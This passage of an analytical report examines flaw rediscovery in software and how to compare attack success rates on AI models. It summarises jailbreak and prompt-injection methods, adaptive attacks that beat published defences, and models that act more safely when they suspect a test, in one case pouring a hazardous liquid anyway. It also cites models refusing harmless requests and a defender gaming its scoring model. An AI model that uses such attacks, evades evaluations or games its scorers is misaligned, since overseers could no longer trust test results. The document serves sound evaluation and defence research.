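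Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate using more data. More than one party had independently reported 12.7% of the more than 2,600 flaws they studied across several products. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures are from the corrected paper. The first version put Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher, partly because it counted duplicates generated by Google's own testing software.

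Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, published a lower estimate that year. CyberScoop reports that Lillian Ablon and Timothy Bogart analysed a private collection of more than 200 zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. They estimated that someone else had a 5.7% chance per year of finding and disclosing each one. At that rate, about a quarter would become public within five years.

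The two 2017 estimates measure different things. Herr and colleagues counted repeat reports to software makers, and for Chrome and Android more than 60% of these came within a month of the original disclosure. The RAND flaws came from people who wanted to keep them secret and may have favoured ones that others would struggle to find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND estimate covers flaws that became public, whereas the main worry is that an enemy will find a flaw and keep it secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) warns that the results apply only to similar collections of flaws.

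Together, the estimates suggest that some flaws are easy to find, so several people find them at about the same time, while others stay hidden for years. Rescorla had allowed for this possibility. If so, frequent rediscovery doesn't show that flaws are running out, because people can keep finding the same easy ones while a large stock of hard ones hardly shrinks. Ablon and Herr (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, note that a low rediscovery rate is ambiguous too. There may be so many flaws that fixing one offers little protection, or so few people able to find them that nobody else is likely to find the same one.

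These rates show that rediscovery is not negligible, but they do not settle whether reporting flaws is worthwhile. If p is 12.7%, Rescorla's inequality holds only if private exploitation does at least about seven times as much harm as public exploitation. The true p is probably higher, since the observed rates mostly cover the time before a patch, and an unreported flaw would stay open for much longer. Rescorla expected automatic patching to reduce the harm from public exploitation, and browsers now install most updates by themselves. With fewer unpatched machines left to attack, a lower chance of rediscovery is enough to justify reporting a flaw.

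### AI tools join the search

In 2026, AI tools found 22 flaws in Firefox, and a later AI search found 271. The Firefox flaws that Shi and colleagues collected average about 181 a year, so the later search found about eighteen months' worth at that rate. Mozilla argued that the supply of flaws is finite, which would mean defenders could in principle exhaust it.

The jump from 22 to 271 shows how many flaws earlier searches had missed, but it is little guide to how many remain. For evidence that flaws are running out, Mozilla would need to run the same tool with the same effort on later versions and find fewer, especially in unchanged code. The evidence would be stronger if a more powerful tool also found few. A finite supply of flaws can still be very large, and Firefox gains new code with every release.

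Finding flaws faster can make software safer even if the supply of flaws never runs out. In the earlier example with five new attacks per round, the number of open attacks settles at 500 if testers find each one with probability 0.01 per round. If a better tool raises that probability to 0.1, the number settles at 50. Developers can also run the tool on new code before they release it, so fewer flaws reach users. However, attackers can use similar tools, and they benefit from every flaw they find before the defenders do.

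Microsoft's experience looks less encouraging. Its monthly security updates reached record sizes in 2026, whereas one would expect them to shrink if flaws were running out. But Microsoft sells many products and keeps adding to them, and a record update may simply follow an unusually intensive search for flaws. The counts show that flaws have not run out yet, but not whether fewer remain than before.

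The security firm Mandiant found that attackers now often exploit a flaw before a patch exists. In Rescorla's terms, private exploitation is common among the flaws that attackers use, so finding those flaws sooner would be valuable. The finding doesn't show how likely attackers are to rediscover a typical flaw, because it covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. It also isn't direct evidence about depletion, since attackers could be first to find a flaw whether the supply of flaws is large or small.

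### When the patch itself fails

Anyone studying the depletion of flaws has to decide when to count a flaw as fixed. Ozment and Schechter did so from the first attempt to repair it, even if the repair was faulty. This made sense for dating discoveries, but a faulty patch leaves attackers something to exploit and may show them where to look.

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested patches written by AI agents for five pieces of software with flaws that had no public fix. In one experiment, an AI defender tried to repair the software and an AI attacker then tried to break it again. The attacker could read the patch and, when available, an exploit that had worked on the original software. The defender submitted a code change in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them.

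This result is less decisive than it sounds. The same agents continued from round to round, carrying over what they had learned and the altered software, so the 117 rounds were not independent trials. The attacker also won if the patch stopped the program from building or working properly, even if no exploit succeeded. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins were successful attacks on a working patch. In at least one, a test confirmed that the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it.

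Another measurement from the same study better shows how often patches are incomplete. The researchers looked at 524 intervals between software changes during which the original exploit no longer worked. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other exploit still succeeded. Some of these intervals also share an origin, and some involve half-finished repairs, so 18% is not a failure rate for finished patches.

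The agents also judged their own work unreliably. In a sample of records from the unpublished flaws, 9 of the 12 repairs that the agents called complete, and whose scores were known, fell short of full marks. AI agents did much better on 209 publicly known memory flaws, of which an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repaired 178 (85%). But the test for these flaws checked only that the patched program still built and that the known signs of an exploit were gone, and no attacker then studied the patches.

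If many AI-written patches are incomplete, the number of patches will overstate how much the number of remaining flaws has fallen. Developers can reduce this problem by having an attacker try to defeat each patch before release, as in the experiment.

### How far this evidence applies to AI models

Some of this evidence applies directly to AI products, because much of the code around a model is ordinary software. AI products also have the same problem of search effort.

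Depletion is harder to measure in the model itself, because researchers need to count separate flaws. Even in ordinary software this takes judgement. Ozment and Schechter, for example, merged closely related flaws found within a few days of each other. With jailbreaks, there is often no faulty line of code to show whether two attacks exploit the same flaw. Fifty rewordings of one trick could count as fifty flaws or one, and that choice could determine whether the supply of flaws seems to be shrinking.

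Researchers could also use OpenBSD's archive to tell old flaws from new ones. At least 61% of the code at the end of the study had not changed since the start. A developer can keep every version of a model too, but researchers can't tell when a weakness appeared by comparing the numbers inside two versions. The best substitute is to run a newly found attack on stored older versions. If it works on all of them, the weakness is probably old. If it works only on the latest, a recent change may have introduced the weakness, though a slightly different attack might still work on the older versions.

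A software patch can change a few lines and leave the rest alone, so the remaining old code can get safer as people keep searching it. According to Ozment, the statistical models behind the depletion studies require, among other things, that the software stay the same apart from repairs. Retraining an AI model breaks that requirement because it can change the model's behaviour on requests unrelated to the repair, and replacing the model breaks it completely. Testers may then face a partly new set of flaws before they have worked through the old one.

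Unlike the makers of the software in these studies, a developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can update it for every user at once, without sending attackers a patch to examine. Rescorla noted that the case for fixing flaws gets stronger if makers can fix them without disclosing them. In the inequality, C_pub is then close to zero, so a fix is worthwhile even if an attacker would probably never have found the flaw. Developers of open-weight models can't update every copy, so publishing a flaw helps attackers for as long as old copies remain in use.

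## When two attack success rates can be compared

Researchers can't reliably count the separate flaws in an AI model, so they usually attack it and report the attack success rate. A developer might say that attacks succeeded 40% of the time before a fix and 10% afterwards. The fix may have caused that fall, but the rate can also fall because testers made fewer attempts, scored the answers differently, or used attacks the developer already knew about.

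### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) compare attack tests to clinical trials in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Suppose 40% of patients on the standard treatment survive for three years, and 65% of those on a new treatment do. These figures describe the patients in the trial, so anyone who concludes that the new treatment is better is using them to estimate survival in a wider population. If the 65% were a two-year survival rate, the comparison wouldn't show which treatment was better, however many patients took part, because more people survive two years than three on any treatment.

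An attack success rate is also an estimate, and the threat model determines what it estimates. In Chouldechova and colleagues' definition, a threat model specifies what counts as a success, how often attackers pursue each goal, and the conditions they work under, such as their knowledge and resources. For jailbreaks, each goal is a harmful request. Two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately.

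Published comparisons often fail the first requirement. One study reported that the jailbreak method Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method. But the new method generated 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising one, while the older method generated only one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing a two-year survival rate with a three-year survival rate.

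They also tested how much an attacker gains by repeating a request. They sent each of 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with no jailbreak, at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study of the same requests and model had reported 31% with one try each, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone may explain much of the success attributed to jailbreak methods.

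Some of those requests were also poor examples of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in the other seven. A developer could lower its attack success rate on such a test by training the model to refuse harmless questions, which would make the model less useful and no safer.

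### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt at an attack has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. A developer that allowed 100 attempts per request when testing before a fix, and only one afterwards, could report a fall in attack success rate from 63% to 1% even if the fix did nothing.

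The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. The single-try rate is again 1%, but it stays at 1% after 100 tries per request. A test with one try per request gives the same result for both systems, although an attacker who keeps trying the same request will usually succeed against the first system and almost never against the second.

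Real systems fall in between. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attacks meant to make an AI agent carry out five tasks, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, almost all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so the agent must have resisted some attacks nearly every time.

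The number of attempts can also hide or exaggerate the effect of a fix. Suppose a fix lowers the chance of success from 10% to 5% per attempt. The success rate halves for an attacker who makes one attempt, but with 100 independent attempts it only falls from almost 100% to 99.4%. The single-attempt rate is more relevant if the developer bans users after their first suspicious request. The 100-attempt rate is more relevant for an open-weight model, which attackers can run on their own computers for as long as they like.

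A change in settings can help persistent attackers even when the single-try rate stays the same. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised it on Llama 2 models, the single-try rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose. Some requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally, while others worked less often. These changes cancelled out in the single-try average, but a small chance of success on each try becomes a much larger chance over 49 tries.

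Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that the number of attempts can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. On Vicuna, a small open-weight model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that wraps it in a science-fiction story succeeded on 32%. The rewriting attack could use up to 25 of the model's answers, and the story attack only one. When the researchers allowed both up to five answers, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the story attack rose to 66%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. They recommend reporting how success grows with the number of attempts, which would let readers look up the success rate for the number of attempts they expect from an attacker.

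### Errors by the judge

Testers collect far too many answers to read them all, so they usually have a program, called a judge, decide which attacks succeeded. The judge is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is

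sα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each, yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the judge identifies 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, it identifies 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures. The judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a comparison is fair.

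*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors for the judge used by FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand, then rechecked every answer on which they and the judge disagreed, without seeing the judge's verdict. The judge missed 20 of 60 real jailbreaks in biology (33%) and 5 of 44 in hacking (11.4%). It raised no false alarms in either field.

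Suppose the true success rate is 60%. A judge that misses 11.4% of successes would report about 53%, and one that misses 33% would report about 40%. If a developer switched from the first judge to the second between tests, successful attacks would seem to have fallen by about a quarter even if the model hadn't changed. Keeping the same judge doesn't always prevent this error. After a fix, successful attacks can produce vaguer or more disguised answers, and the judge may miss more of them. Testers therefore need to check the judge's verdicts by hand on answers from the model before and after the fix.

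FAR.AI's error rates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 23% to 46% for biology and 5% to 24% for hacking. For the two models that attacks often broke, the judge had counted roughly half of the sampled answers as jailbreaks. In a test where the judge counts far fewer answers as jailbreaks, the jailbreaks it misses could be a larger share of the real total.

Cruder judges can make much larger errors. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

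Often several parts of a test change at once. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. The test compares how often models give unsafe answers to plain requests and to the same requests disguised by a jailbreak. Jailbreaks raised the rate by an average of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the benchmark's earlier version. The models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed between versions, and Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall as direct evidence of improved safety. For the smaller models in the new test, the increase was about 21 points, close to the old average.

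### Attacks that have gone stale

Running the same test before and after a fix avoids these problems but creates another. If the developer has trained the new version on the test's attacks, a lower rate may only mean the model has learned to recognise those attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a benchmark can't compare two versions of a system if the developer used it to train one of them.

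A test that CAISI published in January 2025 shows how large this problem can be. It used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an AI agent works in simulated office, travel, messaging and banking software and meets hidden instructions from an attacker. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. CAISI and the UK's AISI developed new attacks for the upgraded model using a random selection of the office tasks, then tried them on others they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the testers had designed them only for office tasks.

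The agent's model was the same in both measurements, so the rise from 11% to 81% came from better attacks. Someone who compared the two versions of Claude using only the old attacks would have seen a real improvement against those attacks, but learned little about how the newer version would do against an attacker who adapts. The 81% doesn't show that the upgrade failed to make Claude safer, because CAISI didn't report how well the new attacks worked on the previous version, or how well the testers could have done against it with the same effort.

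CAISI has since tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them easier to hijack than leading US models. It also helped analyse a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

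These rates are far below 81%, but they aren't evidence that agents became harder to hijack after January 2025. The 81% is the success rate of the best attack a team of specialists found. The competition rates count every attempt, including early experiments and attempts by beginners, and most attacks also had to stay hidden. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real use.

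Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate depended heavily on which attacks were used, even though the model did not change between measurements. After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, five times the success rate against it in the competition. None of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5, but at least half of those that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 worked again.

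That last figure also shows how a developer can overestimate a fix. Suppose a developer collects attacks that each worked once, makes a fix and finds that only half of them still work. The fix may not have stopped the other half, because many attacks work only some of the time and some got into the collection by luck. If half would have failed on a second run without the fix, the fix achieved nothing. To find out, the developer has to rerun the collection on the old version as well.

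The organisers gave each company the attacks on its own models, which helps them make fixes but makes those attacks less useful for later tests. They planned to hold the competition regularly, with new scenarios and current models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests have to keep adapting in this way. New rounds produce new attacks, but a lower attack success rate in a later round could come from harder scenarios or less skilled participants. A fairer comparison would put the old and new versions of a model in the same round without telling participants which is which.

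### Differences due to chance

Even a well-designed test gives slightly different results each time, because it covers only some of the possible requests and the model's answers are partly random. As with retests of a single attack, the true success rate could still be about 1% after 300 independent attempts all fail, because the chance of that happening at a 1% success rate is 0.99^300, or about 5%. More generally, after n failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

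The limit applies only to attempts like those in the test. A developer who tests one malicious email 300 times learns about that email, but very little about the next one an attacker writes. Similarly, 300 small variations of one jailbreak may all fail for the same reason, and would then provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated attacks.

Comparing two small rates takes more data than people tend to expect. Suppose 12 of 200 attacks (6%) succeed before a fix and 6 of a different 200 (3%) succeed afterwards. If the fix did nothing, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would still occur nearly one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −1 to +7 percentage points, so the new version could be slightly worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 6% to 3%, the developer would need about 750 attacks on each version.

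Testers can often learn more from the same number of attacks by running each attack on both versions, which is called paired testing. Attacks that succeed on both versions, or fail on both, give no evidence about which version is safer, so the comparison depends only on attacks whose result changed. If the fix did nothing, each of these was as likely to change from success to failure as from failure to success. The table shows two ways in which 200 attacks could succeed 12 times on the old version and 6 times on the new one.

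| Result | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on both versions | 6 | 0 |
| Succeeded only on the old version | 6 | 12 |
| Succeeded only on the new version | 0 | 6 |
| Failed on both versions | 188 | 182 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven if the fix did nothing | 3% | 24% |

In example A, all six changes were improvements, which is fairly good evidence that the fix worked. In example B, the fix may have stopped some attacks and let others in, or the changes may just be noise. The totals are the same in both, so readers can't tell the two cases apart if a developer publishes only totals. Researchers often skip this kind of analysis. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of filters against jailbreaks, states that its tests are unpaired and treat all prompts as independent.

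A paired comparison has to use attacks that testers chose without looking at the results on either version. If testers include only attacks that worked on the old version, any change in the results will look like an improvement, even if the fix did nothing.

A confidence interval covers only the error that comes from testing a limited sample. It doesn't cover errors from a judge that misses successes, from requests that aren't harmful, or from attacks that the developer has trained against. If the true rate is 60% and the judge misses a third of successes, the measured rate in a test with 10,000 attacks will be about 40%, with an interval of about one point either way. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be about 20 points too low. In the hijacking competition, Dziemian and colleagues could put the success rate against agents using software tools between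 4.68% and 4.96%. This is a very precise estimate of how often those participants succeeded in those scenarios, but not of how often criminals will succeed against a particular company's agent.

### Models that recognise a test

All the tests so far rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. Some models detect signs that they are being tested and mention this in their reasoning, the text they write before answering. If they also behave more safely when they detect these signs, the test will make them look safer than they are.

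*SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark that gives models hazardous tasks, including controlling a robot. Among episodes with visible reasoning, it found such suspicions in 19% of those where the model responded once and 6% of those where it acted repeatedly and saw the results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the cases, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests. Suspicion did not always lead to caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse, but decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

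If suspicion does make models safer, a change in how often they suspect a test can look like the effect of a fix. A model with DeepSeek's two rates that suspects a test 10% of the time would act unsafely in 37.5% of test episodes. If a later version suspected a test 50% of the time, the figure would fall to 31.5%, even though both versions act unsafely 39% of the time when they suspect nothing. Training can change how often a model suspects a test. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined three successive training stages of OLMo 3, an open-weight model, in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. The model mentioned being tested about equally often after the first two stages, but much more often after the last, which used reinforcement learning.

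Signs of a test can also make a model look less safe. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 37 open-weight models, outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when requests were presented as hypothetical. In some cases, changes in framing raised compliance with harmful requests by as much as 30 points. A model's ability to detect a test was only weakly related to how its behaviour changed, so testers can't measure that ability once and subtract its effect from the attack success rate.

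Feng and colleagues tried to suppress models' recognition of tests by changing their internal activity. They identified the 5,000 neurons, small units in a model's network, whose activity differed most when the model was writing about being tested, and held each at its usual level. Before this change, 12.6% to 51.8% of answers mentioned a test, depending on the model and the test. Afterwards, at most 1.4% did. QwQ-32B, another open-weight model, also refused fewer harmful requests, even when it had not mentioned a test. Losing the mentions of a test explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, so a tester who discarded every answer that mentioned a test would remove little of the effect. About half of the fall occurred because the same neurons also contribute directly to refusal. Holding these neurons at their usual level therefore weakens a safeguard as well as recognition of the test,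 and the measured attack success rate may be higher than it would be in real use.

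## Experiments that repair a defence and attack it again

Researchers can learn more about a fix if they control both the repair and the attacks. In the basic experiment, they attack a system, repair it using the attacks that worked, and attack it again. The conclusions they can draw depend on which attacks they use the second time.

Repeating the old attacks can support only the retest claim. To support the variant claim, researchers need to test variants they did not use in the repair. To support the effort claim, they need to run an adaptive attacker with the same budget against the old and new versions. None of these tests can support the harm claim, because they involve no real attackers or victims.

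### Loops that find and fix flaws

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) automated this experiment at Meta. The researchers started with a 65-billion-parameter Llama model that could follow instructions but had little safety training. One copy, the attacker, wrote harmful requests and another, the defender, answered them, while two scoring models rated the answers for safety and helpfulness. The researchers then trained the attacker on the requests that drew unsafe answers and the defender on the answers that were both safe and helpful. The table shows how often the defender gave unsafe answers over four rounds.

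| Source of the requests | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test written for the study | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Fixed test from Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New requests from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Between the first two rounds, the rate on the study's fixed test fell by a third, while the retrained attacker became slightly more successful. By the end, the attacker's success rate was still about twice the rate on the fixed test. The attacker's success rate fell in the last two rounds, but it may have been running out of new attacks, because it had only learned to imitate its earlier successes. The researchers stopped after round four partly because the attacker no longer found enough successful attacks to train on. They suggested that further progress would need human attackers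 or other attack methods.

The measured improvement also depends on who or what scores the answers. When scored by the same safety model that chose the training examples, unsafe answers on the study's own test fell by 84.7%. When scored by human raters, they fell by only about half, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The defender had probably learned in part to get good scores from the safety model rather than to give safer answers.

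Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a similar "break-fix" cycle, but with human testers. Staff trained small language models on safety examples, scored them on benchmarks, and passed the best candidates to a separate red team, whose findings guided the next round of training. The red team imitated ordinary users who ask for harmful content directly and somewhat more skilled ones who use known jailbreaks. After several rounds, harmful answers to prompts the red team had used fell by 75% on average. Because the red team's findings had also shaped the training, this figure mainly supports the claim that repaired models do better when retested on attacks already found.

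The red team later tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a newer model in the series. It usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks, but role-playing over several turns got it to produce harmful content in all four languages tested. The Phi-3 models also refused many harmless requests. On one benchmark, Phi-3-mini refused 75.0% of harmful prompts and 23.2% of harmless ones, while a Llama 3 model refused 81.5% and 2.4%.

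More recent work tries to keep the attacks varied. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both attacker and defender, learning from both roles at once. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, its attacks settled into a few themes. Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning. The attacker also earned points when the defender refused a harmless request, so the defender couldn't win by refusing everything. This training reduced attack success rates by up to 95% on models that already had safety training.

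Liu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of this game, no prompt draws an unsafe answer at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof assumes that unsafe answers score below zero and a plain refusal scores exactly zero. The defender's average score at equilibrium must then be at least zero, since it could get zero by always refusing. If any prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could do better by always using that prompt, so the players would not be at equilibrium. Real training may never reach an equilibrium, though, and "unsafe" here means whatever the scoring model rates as unsafe.

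*MTSA* (2025) extends these loops to attacks that span several turns of conversation. *CoDeL* (2026) and *CoER* (2026) extend them to prompt injection, training attackers and defenders together.

### What one example can teach a filter

A developer may see only one example of a new jailbreak before it has to respond. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much protection a developer can get from that example in *Rapid Response*. They tested six jailbreak methods on three language models, each protected by an input filter. For each method, they gave another language model one successful example and had it write 1,000 imitations aimed at different harmful requests. They then compared five ways of using these imitations to improve the defence.

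Retraining the filter worked best. It cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and of variants left out of the training by 93.6%. These variants included attacks that disguised the request with a different code or added a second trick. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter was trained on the original examples alone, and about 1.3% of the time when all the imitations were added.

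In another method, a language model wrote text patterns for the filter to block. Using one example of each jailbreak, this method cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, but it did much worse than retraining on the variants. A developer who tested only attacks of the same kind would have overestimated how well it worked.

These results are good evidence for the variant claim, and they show that one repair can sometimes block most of a family of attacks. They are weaker evidence about adaptive attackers, because the researchers chose the variants in advance and nobody redesigned an attack after studying the new filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer produces its updates might exploit that knowledge. Rapid response also requires the developer to notice the jailbreak in time, and it helps little if a single harmful answer can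 do great damage.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt. The attack success rates originally reported were near zero for most of the defences. Under adaptive attack, they were above 90% for most of the twelve.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. Their automated methods generated an attack, tested it on the system, and revised the attack based on the response. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

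The table covers seven defences against prompt injection, all protecting an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AgentDojo benchmark. The automated attacker had up to 800 attempts at each task. The median number of attempts covers only the tasks where the attacker succeeded.

| Defence | Success of a ready-made attack | Success of the adaptive attacker | Median attempts needed | Normal tasks the agent completed |
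|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON (runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

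Of the six defences, PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it roughly halved the number of normal tasks the agent could do. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attacker reached 96%. Attacks on two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, succeeded 98% and 100% of the time. StruQ, another defence that relies on training, failed in every case tested, as did Data Sentinel, a detector that had been reported to miss almost no attacks.

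The original tests were misleading partly because they reused attacks written before the defence existed, and many of the defences had been trained on similar attacks. Some developers had used automated attackers, but these were usually general-purpose, had small budgets and weren't adapted to the defence.

Ready-made attacks can also be too weak to test a defence. The one in the table never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence on that model would have shown an attack success rate of 0%. The adaptive attacker succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model and 47% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting therefore seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini, although it did almost nothing for Gemini. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break the defences on GPT-5 Mini too.

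Even the adaptive rates may be too low, because a defence that withstands an automated attacker may still fail against a determined group of people. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attacker tried, the automated attacker succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. The comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario while the automated attacker had only one run.

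Adaptive attacks that need few queries can also expose the problem. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard blocked every ready-made attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but an adaptive method of this kind succeeded 28.0% of the time. The original twelve defences did not include Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic builds for its own models.

### Are these attackers realistic?

Defenders can reply that most real attackers know less and have fewer resources than the attackers in these tests. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecPO* that their tests let the attacker know the user's request and the harmless data around the injection, which a stranger sending an email often wouldn't know. When Nasr and colleagues tested filters, the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt.

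Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. By that standard, a defence fails even if it increases the time an attack takes from one minute to one day. In the investment game described earlier, such an increase could be enough to deter an attack. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

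The objection about budgets is weaker than the one about access. In the table, the typical successful attack took between 13 and 46 attempts, which many real attackers could make. Attackers may not see how a victim's assistant responds, but if anyone can buy the product, they can practise on their own account first.

Giving test attackers extra access can also make up for limited skill. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) studies AI agents that cheat on benchmarks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Defences built against a weaker agent that could read the scoring code also helped against a stronger agent that couldn't. A developer could similarly prepare for more capable attackers by giving current test attackers extra access.

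*SecPO* describes a later defence from a team that includes Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, who had worked on both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, and Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the automated search attacks for Nasr and colleagues. The team identified two weaknesses in how Meta-SecAlign was trained. The training discouraged the model from behaving very differently from the undefended model, even on injected text, where the undefended model's behaviour was unsafe. The training also included only weak attacks.

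The new method instead compares the model's answer with the one the undefended model would have given without the injection. It also trains on the strongest of up to 240 attempted injections for each example. The researchers then used the adaptive attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*, with up to 800 attempts per task. It succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the new model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Two other adaptive attacks also did much worse against the new model, whose scores on nine benchmarks of ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

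This is much better evidence than a test with old attacks, because the attacker could adapt its wording to the repaired model and had the same number of attempts against both models. It supports the effort claim for these attack methods. But the researchers had all three methods before they finished the defence, and someone may still design a new method that gets past it.

Repairs outside the model may be harder to get around. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary code to check each answer before the user saw it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.02% for attacks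 like those tested. This check works because code can search an answer for a known secret, and the same method can't recognise all harmful advice.

Nasr and colleagues left out another group of defences, in which the agent commits to its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios an injection could not change the plan, so the attack was bound to fail. Such defences suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read untrusted text before it can decide what to do.

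### Fixes that fit the test

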